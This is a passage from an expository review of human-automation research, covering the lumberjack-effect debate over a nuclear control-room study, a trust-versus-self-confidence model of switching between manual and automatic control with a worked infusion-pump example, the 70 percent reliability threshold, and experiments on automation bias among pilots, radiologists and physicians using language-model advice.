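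The boundary is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with a plausible explanation, but not an established threshold. A hospital could use it as a reason to test a dose-recommending system more carefully than a diagnostic one, but shouldn't assume that a purely diagnostic system is safe.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with data from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, to see whether results from students carry over to professionals doing complex work. Eight crews of licensed operators used a computerised procedure system, which guides a crew through a sequence of checks and actions and can do some of them itself. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, beginning with manual.

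Every scenario started with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, lasting about half an hour. One of 16 small pilot valves failed, which left a larger relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system couldn't continue. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. A further fault and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the relief system open again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve while other things were going wrong.

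The degree of automation did not significantly affect crews' workload or how quickly or well they handled the failure. It accounted for 30 percent of the variation in their measured situation awareness, which rose with more automation.

These results resembled those of an earlier experiment at a French simulator, which Jamieson and Skraaning had reanalysed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. There, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers working alone, not licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined a 2009 experiment in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and examined 17 probable cases, but performance had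 not dropped as expected.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected to the nuclear study on five grounds. Their most important objection was that the study didn't test a failure of the automation. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation supporting the operator breaks down or makes a mistake. A valve broke in the simulator, but the procedure system stayed available and gave no false instructions. A more automated aid that keeps working might reasonably help a crew handle a broken valve.

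Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out that the procedure system could not proceed, and Endsley, who sides with Wickens on most of the dispute, agreed that this was representative of many automation failures. Automation does often stop when it meets a situation it can't handle. But this is a mild failure, because the crew could see that the system had stopped. The study provides little evidence about a procedure system that tells the crew to open the wrong valve, with no sign that anything is wrong.

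The second objection was to how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario the crew may have worked out what they hadn't understood at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that experienced operators keep a running memory of events, and that the stuck valve had challenged the crews throughout. That is a fair reason to think the questionnaire measured something, but the reported increase in awareness is still their weakest finding, because a crew that had lost track of the plant for ten minutes could have answered well afterwards.

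Eight crews is also a small sample, so the study might have missed a real drop in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection more convincingly by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect. They again found no effect on response time or task performance. They could still have missed a small effect, but they should have detected a collapse of the kind that a tau of −.90 suggests.

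Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. This is true, but it matters less than it seems because hardly anyone disputes that automation helps while it works.

The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. They reported more difficulty with being out of the loop as automation increased, and rated their co-operation with the system less favourably. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews performed no worse, and suggested that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Wickens and his co-authors thought this dismissive. The ratings deserve some weight because operators who feel out of the loop may be working harder to keep up, and a longer or stranger failure might have exposed a problem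 that these scenarios didn't.

The study is decent evidence against a rule that more automation always makes failures worse, whoever the operators are. It doesn't show that professionals are immune to this effect, and Wickens and colleagues concluded that the question was still open.

### What should count as a failure?

The argument over the stuck valve led to a broader one about how automation can go wrong. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification that distinguished elementary failures, systemic failures, breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, and human or organisational mistakes. Fifteen commentaries followed. On the ward, a pump that loses power is an elementary failure. A system that keeps adjusting the dose because a detached sensor reads zero is a systemic failure, since every part of the software is working as designed. If the system switches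 to a mode that the physician doesn't know exists, the interaction has broken down. A hospital that never trained the physician to use the pump has made an organisational mistake.

Laboratory experiments cover this range poorly. In their commentary, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on automated driving and found that 88 percent involved unexpected or hidden modes of operation, while only two used a systemic failure. Yet the MCAS software on the 737 MAX failed systemically, acting as programmed on a false sensor reading.

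The type of failure could easily change where performance breaks down, or whether it does. When a pump loses power, a physician who has been setting it by hand has an obvious advantage. When a sensor comes loose, a highly automated system that compares several readings might detect the fault before any physician would, while an equally automated system that relies on a single sensor might hide it for hours.

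Shayne Loft, who runs such experiments, also pointed out that participants in the laboratory usually face a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn little about the system except how often it fails. In aviation and defence, he had seen operators learn which conditions the automation handled poorly and prepare to step in. This could explain why licensed crews coped better than the experiments with students suggest, although nobody has shown that it does.

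Endsley was not persuaded that the classification mattered much, because no evidence yet showed that people respond differently to its different types of failure. She also accused Jamieson and Skraaning of treating the lumberjack effect as a law that a few contrary results could refute. In her view, the effect is only that problems become more likely as automation increases, and it depends on other factors such as the display, training and competing tasks. They replied that the original model makes a general prediction about the degree of automation and doesn't include those factors. Both sides have a point. Endsley's version is more believable but much harder to test, because almost any null result could be due to a good display or a well-trained crew.

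Endsley's strongest evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory is a 2019 list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. By her count, 58 percent involved operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that experienced pilots can have this problem, which the nuclear study also gives strong reason to believe. But the list leaves out flights on which the same automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident, so it can't show that risk rises with the degree of automation, let alone where it rises sharply.

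More recent experiments have been narrower. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (*Human Factors*, 2025) examined how the reliability of one degree of automation affects people's ability to detect the failure of a higher one in simulated air traffic control. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024) looked for warning signs in the operator. Participants did worse on returning to manual control when their trust in the automation had risen above their own usual level, but only if that usual level was average or high. Their workload made no difference. If this holds for professionals, a physician whose trust in a pump has grown over a week without errors could take over from it less safely, even though its degree of automation hasn't changed.

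## When do operators switch from manual to automatic control and back?

In many systems, operators decide when to switch between manual and automatic control. Researchers have mostly explained these decisions by comparing how much operators trust the machine with how confident they are of doing the job without it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which then shapes whether the operator intends to rely on it. Reliance is the behaviour that follows if circumstances allow. Someone who trusts an automatic controller may still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

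Operators can also trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in control for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### The pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how operators choose between manual and automatic control in the early 1990s, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992) reports four experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. The plant had three automatic controllers, and operators could also control it manually. Over a series of trials, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The plant developed both transient and continuous faults.

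*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant that processed orange juice. Operators controlled the heater and the rates of the juice supply pump and a steam pump. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. The simulation included time lags, so they couldn't immediately see the full effect of a change.

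In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Trust kept falling for a while after the fault and took time to recover once the plant was working again. Lee and Moray called this inertia.

In the second experiment, operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control otherwise. They seldom split a trial between the two. A physician who has little trust in the pump may therefore leave it on automatic because setting the dose by hand seems even riskier, while a more experienced colleague who trusts it just as little may switch to manual.

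Lee and Moray's time series model, which predicts each trial partly from earlier ones, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Trust and self-confidence can't explain all of this, because the model also included each operator's previous use of automation and personal bias for or against it. People who used a controller in the last trial are likely to use it in the next one for many reasons, including habit.

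The third experiment gave similar results with different faults. Operators' personal biases also matched their general attitudes to automation, so the biases were probably more than statistical artifacts. Two operators who saw the same faults and gave the same ratings could still make different choices.

The experiments can't fully separate cause from effect, because the researchers controlled the faults rather than the trust. Using a controller shows the operator how good it is, which changes the operator's trust and so affects whether they use it again. But other studies found the same general pattern. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators of another simulated process used automation they trusted and preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) compared automation with human partners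 and found a similar relationship between trust and handing over tasks, though it was weaker with human partners.

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, and Muir and Moray also found less monitoring where trust was higher. A physician who trusts the pump may therefore be slow to discover a reason to stop trusting it.

### A model with a threshold

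Gao and Lee turned these findings into a model that predicts when an operator will switch. They adapted decision field theory, a psychological theory in which someone's preference shifts during deliberation until it is strong enough to settle the choice. They extended the theory from single decisions to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

The model starts with the operator's belief about how capable the automation is. When information about its true capability *C* is available, the belief *B* moves towards it at each step *n*:

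*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + [*C*(*n* − 1) − *B*(*n* − 1)]/*b*₁.

The number *b*₁, which is at least 1, describes how well the display conveys the machine's quality. If *b*₁ is 1, the operator's belief about that quality catches up with it in one step, and if *b*₁ is 100, the operator barely notices a gradual change.

Trust then follows belief:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*)*T*(*n* − 1) + *sB*(*n*) + noise.

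The number *s*, between 0 and 1, controls the inertia. When *s* is small, today's trust is mostly yesterday's. The noise stands for everything else that makes trust fluctuate, such as wandering attention. Self-confidence, *SC*, follows the same equation, with the operator's belief about their own manual ability replacing the belief about the machine.

Gao and Lee define the preference for automatic control as the difference between the two:

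*P*(*n*) = *T*(*n*) − *SC*(*n*).

An operator working manually switches to automatic control when *P* rises above a threshold, θ, and switches back when *P* falls below −θ. Between those values, the operator keeps the current mode. Gao and Lee expect a higher threshold when a decision is important, complex or risky, because people then deliberate for longer.

### Two switching points

Suppose a physician's self-confidence in setting the pump stays at .60, θ is .10 and *s* is .2. These numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has no noise, and the physician's belief about the pump's capability is always correct. The pump is on automatic and trust starts at .80. Then a sensor deteriorates and the pump's capability falls to .40.

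At the first step trust becomes .8 × .80 + .2 × .40 = .72, and it then falls by less at each step. The physician switches to manual when trust drops below .60 − .10 = .50. If somebody then repairs the sensor and the physician can see that the pump's capability is back to .80, trust must exceed .60 + .10 = .70 before the physician switches back.

| Step | Capability | Trust | Preference | Control |
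|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .80 | .80 | +.20 | Automatic |
| 4 | .40 | .56 | −.04 | Automatic |
| 6 | .40 | .50 (just above) | −.10 (just above) | Automatic |
| 7 | .40 | .48 | −.12 | Manual |
| 8 | .80 | .55 | −.05 | Manual |
| 12 | .80 | .70 (just below) | +.10 (just below) | Manual |
| 13 | .80 | .72 | +.12 | Automatic |

The physician switches to manual control at step 7 and back to automatic at step 13. The physician's trust in the pump is almost the same at steps 4 and 8, but the pump is in control at step 4 and the physician is in control at step 8. When trust is between .50 and .70, one also has to know who was in control before to tell who is in control now. Engineers call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and they build it into thermostats so that the heating doesn't keep turning on and off.

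The gap between the switching points can keep a physician using the worse form of control. If the pump's capability had fallen only to .55, trust would have settled at .55 and never reached the lower switching point, so the physician would have kept using a pump that was slightly worse than manual control. A physician already on manual would never switch to a pump with a capability of .65, even though it was slightly better. With noise in the model, a random fluctuation would eventually push trust past a switching point, but that could take a long time.

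Manual work can also move the switching points. In the data that Gao and Lee used, operators' self-confidence rose considerably when they took over during automation faults. If taking over raised the physician's self-confidence from .60 to .70, trust would have to exceed .80 before the physician switched the pump back to automatic. Since the repaired pump's capability is .80, trust would approach that value without exceeding it.

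### When quality shows only in use

The example assumed that the physician could see the repaired pump's quality while working by hand. This is sometimes realistic. Air traffic controllers, for example, can watch how well a radar is working even when they don't accept its information. But people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it, and an infusion pump switched to manual may give no sign of what it would have done in automatic mode.

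In the model, an operator without information gradually returns to their initial belief, *B*(0):

*B*(*n*) = *B*(*n* − 1) + [*B*(0) − *B*(*n* − 1)]/*b*₀.

The larger *b*₀ is, the longer the most recent belief lasts. Suppose the physician's initial belief was .80 and *b*₀ is 50, a value Gao and Lee used in their simulations. The physician switches to manual at step 7 as before, with a belief of .40, but now doesn't see the repair. Belief rises slowly, trust follows, and the pump goes back on automatic after 73 steps instead of six.

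The repair did not cause that return. The physician would have tried the pump again after 73 steps even if nobody had fixed the sensor, because the bad experience had faded. A physician whose initial belief was .65, but whose trust had risen to .80 through good experience, would never go back to the pump, because trust would settle at .65. First impressions therefore matter much more when operators can judge a machine only while it is in use.

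In Gao and Lee's simulations, people returned to automation more slowly when they couldn't observe it from manual control. Gao and Lee suggest this as one possible reason why earlier experiments disagreed. In Lee and Moray's 1992 work, trust in an automatic pump did not fully recover after the pump became more reliable, while participants in two other studies went back to automation without delay once it had recovered. The studies also differed in other ways.

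A designer could shorten the wait by showing the operator, during manual control, what the automation would have done. On the ward, the pump's screen might display the dose it would have chosen. The physician could then see the pump improve without putting a patient at risk.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran the orange juice plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Every trial began in automatic control, but operators could turn it off at any time. After some trials without faults, either automatic or manual control began to fail, and the faults grew. Half the participants heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise.

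Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials. Across the four combinations of sound and fault order, the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. But they had chosen some of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted these same data. The percentages therefore show that the model can reproduce the behaviour, but are little evidence that it would predict the behaviour of a new group of operators. Gao and Lee call for more validation with different tasks.

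The simulations with altered settings are more informative. In one condition, the full model accounted for 79 percent of the variation. Removing the threshold reduced this to 6 percent, because the simulated operators kept switching modes within a trial, while real operators mostly stayed in one mode for a whole trial. Raising the threshold from about .27 to .70 reduced the fit to 4 percent, because the simulated operators then hardly ever changed their first choice.

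Removing the inertia from the trust equation, by setting *s* to 1, made much less difference: the model still accounted for 77 percent. The data are therefore strong evidence for a threshold of roughly the right size. They also rule out trust that ignores the machine's performance altogether, but otherwise provide little evidence for one rate of change in trust over another. The main evidence for inertia is the ratings that operators gave in the experiments.

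Gao and Lee also plotted how likely the simulated operators were to use automatic control at each difference between trust and self-confidence. If *x* is the difference, the percentage was approximately

100/(1 + *e*^(−5.13(*x* + .09))).

When trust and self-confidence are equal, this gives about 61 percent, because the simulated operators began with a bias towards automation. It gives 88 percent when trust exceeds self-confidence by .30 and 25 percent when self-confidence exceeds trust by .30. Each simulated operator switches abruptly, but the average across many operators and trials changes fairly gradually. A hospital that recorded only the average use of its pumps could easily miss sudden switches by individual physicians.

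The model simplifies in three ways. It represents capability as a single number, which Gao and Lee acknowledge would be hard to estimate for a complex system. It treats control as either automatic or manual, although many systems have modes in between. It assumes that the information operators get depends on which mode they are using but not on how much they trust the machine, even though Lee's experiments had found that people look less at automation they trust.

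### Is an aid below 70 percent reliability worse than none?

Predicting when people will use automation is different from determining when they would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) concluded that a diagnostic aid, which tells an operator whether something is wrong, is more likely to make performance worse than better if its reliability is below about 70 percent. Researchers often cite this estimate.

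*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability at which an imperfect aid neither helps nor hurts performance. They found 16 studies that compared people working with and without such an aid. Participants always had the raw information, so they could check the aid or ignore it, and they knew from training or instructions that it made mistakes. The studies yielded 35 comparisons, most of which Wickens and Dixon scored +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a straight line through the scores, which crossed zero at a reliability of .70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .63 to .77.

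Rein and colleagues wanted a minimum standard for Conflict Probe, a tool that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was considering showing its warnings on the controllers' radar display, but controllers thought it raised too many false alarms. Before relying on the 70 percent figure, they repeated the analysis with a better method, which measured the size of each effect and not just whether it was statistically significant. They also dropped seven of the original studies, mostly because these lacked a suitable comparison with unaided work, and added three others.

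With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, their line crossed zero at a reliability of .65, close to the original estimate. But the confidence interval now ran from .39 to .72, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was right 67 percent of the time helped people a great deal. In a simulation of unmanned flight, people with an 80 percent reliable aid did slightly worse than people with none, though the difference wasn't significant.

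All the harmful effects came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues. Without these, there is no crossing point, because every other aid either helped or made no difference. This is a serious weakness in a figure that people quote as a general rule. The two studies may still have found a real effect, since their participants were doing several things at once and the aided task wasn't the main one. A busy person has less time to check a poor aid, so the warning might apply better to staff on a crowded ward than to someone working on one problem at a quiet desk.

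The word "reliability" is also misleading, because it means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, an aid that catches 16 of them and raises 48 false alarms is right about 948 patients, so its reliability is almost 95 percent. A broken alarm that never sounds would score 98 percent, because 980 of the patients don't have sepsis. Yet only 16 of the working aid's 64 alarms, or 25 percent, are genuine.

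Rein and colleagues encountered this problem with Conflict Probe. The tool met their 65 percent standard if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored, and failed if they counted none. They tried using the share of alarms that were genuine instead, but found no dependable relationship between that share and the benefit to performance. They concluded that the research couldn't supply a clear standard for the tool, which seems the right conclusion for a hospital as well.

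People do not reliably stop using an aid when it starts to hurt their performance. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, write that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep depending on it below about 75 percent reliability even when they would do better to ignore it. Gao and Lee's threshold would produce a similar result, since the physician in the example keeps using the pump when its capability is .55, despite being able to achieve .60 by hand.

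Operators of diagnostic aids can also check the aid's advice, an option the model leaves out. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier studies and found that people were more likely to follow an aid's alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were genuine. They cross-checked more when the aid was worse. In Schuler's own experiments, participants searched images for threats while doing a tracking task, and accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats to pay more attention to the tracking. Some unchecked reliance is therefore a deliberate trade-off, although it can also lead people to follow wrong advice.

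### Reliance models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work with AI supports the comparison between trust and self-confidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were more likely to delegate a task to an AI when they believed the AI was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own judgement. Belief in the AI had the larger effect, so Gao and Lee's subtraction, which gives trust and self-confidence equal weight, may need adjusting. Confidence measured during the experiment predicted later choices, but confidence measured before the first task didn't significantly predict whether people delegated that task.

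*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust in an AI assistant relied on it too much and people with low trust relied on it too little. The correlations were strong, particularly between low trust and too little reliance (−.74 to −.90). However, they were calculated from averages for each level of trust, which usually correlate more strongly than individual decisions do.

Trust may also fall faster than it rises. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) developed a model that allows different responses to good and bad performance. Using data from 51 people supervising simulated robots that searched for survivors, they fit the model to each person, to clusters of people whose trust responded similarly, and to the whole group. They suggest that the cluster version could let a system estimate a supervisor's trust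 without asking about it often. In the pump example, if trust rose half as fast as it fell (*s* = .1 on the way up), the physician would take 11 steps instead of six to return to automatic.

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) adds perceived risk and mental workload to trust as predictors of when people use automation. Sixteen people drove a simulated car through a city with construction zones and could turn its automation on or off. The automation never made a mistake, but the drivers didn't know that. At intersections they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload. In the model, a driver uses automation if at least one of three conditions holds: trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third.

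For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model was right more than 80 percent of the time about whether the automation was on. For three of those 13, it predicted no switches and was mostly right because these drivers seldom or never switched. Trust and perceived risk explained most of the switching it predicted. Workload mattered for only one driver, probably because nobody had a second task. A physician with six other patients might well switch the pump to automatic because of workload alone.

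Prediction was harder than fitting. Jeevanandam and Jain took seven drivers whom the model had fitted well, refitted it to the first half of each drive, and tested it on the second half. It was over 80 percent accurate for four drivers, and for one driver it predicted all three takeovers. For the other three, accuracy was 67, 41 and 36 percent. The driver at 41 percent had reported no change in workload during the first half, so there was no data for estimating how such changes would affect that person.

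The thresholds varied between drivers, which agrees with the individual differences that Lee and Moray found. At a trust rating of .60, a driver with a threshold of .70 would use manual control and one with a threshold of .40 would use automatic control. Each driver in this model turns automation on and off at the same level of trust, if risk and workload don't interfere, whereas Gao and Lee's operators turn it on at a higher level than the one at which they turn it off.

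*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) also casts some doubt on separate switching points, at least for groups. It simulated many people who learn about an AI partly by observing one another. As social influence grew, people relied on the AI too much and almost stopped verifying its output. But groups that started with high trust and groups that started with low trust reached the same end state. Hysteresis, a lasting effect of past conditions, appeared only in a simplified version of the mathematics with very strong links between people. The simulation isn't calibrated to measurements of real users, and it concerns how reliance spreads through a group rather than one operator's decision to switch control, so it doesn't refute Gao and Lee.

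An experiment could test the two switching points more directly by slowly making a machine worse and then better while the same operators use it and can always see how well it is working. The changes would have to be slow enough for trust to keep up, because a lag in trust would also delay the return to automatic control. If Gao and Lee are right, operators would switch back only when the machine was clearly better than when they abandoned it.

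## When does a machine's recommendation become the decision in practice?

Many systems have no switch for passing control to the machine. On the ward, the physician must still approve the doses, but the computer effectively decides them if the physician comes to sign whatever it recommends. The software doesn't change, and most of the doses don't either, because the computer is usually right. Researchers therefore look at what people do when it is wrong.

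Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it (an omission error). A physician makes a commission error by giving a dose that the computer calculated from a mistyped body weight, and an omission error by overlooking a patient's falling blood pressure because no alarm sounded. Complacency is closely related, and means watching a machine too little because it nearly always works.

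### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in the late 1990s. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always correct.

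The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for those who didn't. They handled roughly eleven more events correctly among the 88 where the aid was right, and roughly six fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same however often the aid made mistakes, it would stop helping overall once it was wrong about one event in five. That figure is rough, partly because the researchers counted any button press,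 even a wrong one, as noticing an event the aid hadn't flagged.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were right when 94 percent were, so overrating it doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who thought it made more mistakes did follow fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −.44). But following wrong instructions correlated more strongly (.66) with feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. A physician could therefore sincerely believe that the computer is often wrong and still sign what it recommends.

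A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference, although the second student also had multiplication problems to do, and a partner without another task might have helped more. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction and telling students that they must verify also made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

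Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots. Every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert to do so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

### Why people stop checking

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears mostly when people monitor a machine while doing other work. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice doesn't remove it. People monitor better when a machine's reliability varies than when it stays constant.

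It can also be reasonable to check less. Suppose that checking a dose properly takes three minutes and the computer is wrong in one case in 200. On average, the physician then does ten hours of checking per error. If other patients are waiting, skipping some checks may be the right choice, for much the same reason that Aghion and Tirole's busy superior signs a subordinate's proposal. But the physician seldom learns which of the skipped checks would have caught an error.

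The timing of a recommendation also matters. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often automate a decision they only meant to support. If the computer's answer comes first, the person starts from it and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. A physician who reads "sepsis" before examining the patient may never seriously consider heart failure.

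One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holmberg and colleagues think this only partly works, because people then anchor on their own answer and still have to make sense of an analysis they had no part in. They are more hopeful about systems that ask questions, or that present evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one. They base this on argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that a lot of automation may be fine when time is short or little is at stake.

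Institutions can make it harder and riskier to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Suppose a hospital requires a written reason for every rejected dose and none for an accepted one. An unsure physician can agree with one click, or spend two minutes typing a reason to disagree, which leaves a record of the disagreement. If the patient then deteriorates, that record looks worse for the physician than a signed recommendation would. The hospital could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Some evidence suggests that accountability can also make people less likely to defer to the machine. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy.

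### Physicians and radiologists given wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists put each of 50 mammograms into a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

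Experience can protect people better than it did in the mammogram experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23 percent with them. The most experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. Nine readers is a small group, but the difference between the experiments may be real, because an expert can often tell a harmless widening from an aneurysm, while choosing a BI-RADS category probably leaves more room for doubt.

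Training people to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse physicians did with bad advice than they would have done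 unaided.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate the model was on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Skitka's "Verify" prompt may have failed because it appeared beside every instruction, whereas the traffic light marked which recommendations to doubt. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were still relying on machines to judge which recommendations to trust.

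Features that make correct advice more persuasive tend to make wrong advice more persuasive too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about cases, first alone and then with advice from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64 percent of the time, and those who had been right resisted wrong advice 65 percent of the time. When the advice came with a supporting citation, adoption of correct advice rose from 34 to 77 percent, but resistance to wrong advice fell from 92 to 35 percent.

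The format of the advice may matter as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some alone and others with GPT-4's uncorrected output. When GPT-4 was wrong, 25 to 31 percent of diagnoses matched its answer if radiologists saw only the answer, and about 30 percent did if they saw its step-by-step reasoning. If they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, 63 to 80 percent matched the wrong one at the top. That is odd, because doctors list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. But GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the 20 cases in its lists and only four or five in the other formats, so some of the difference may come from the cases.

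People can also resist a machine's analysis and still act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated breast images and decided how to manage the patient, sometimes with a misleading AI estimate of the risk. When they identified the right category despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4 percent of the time. A hospital that audited only its physicians' diagnoses would miss these changes. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened only 4.3 percent of the time.

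A machine can influence a decision even when it withholds its recommendation. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Working alone, they made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time, and they did significantly worse when they saw wrong AI predictions. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm, but the clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

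Part of what researchers measure as automation bias is probably a more general willingness to take advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had.

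### Good advice that people reject

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Disuse gets less attention, perhaps because a doctor who ignores a computer seems to be exercising independent judgment.

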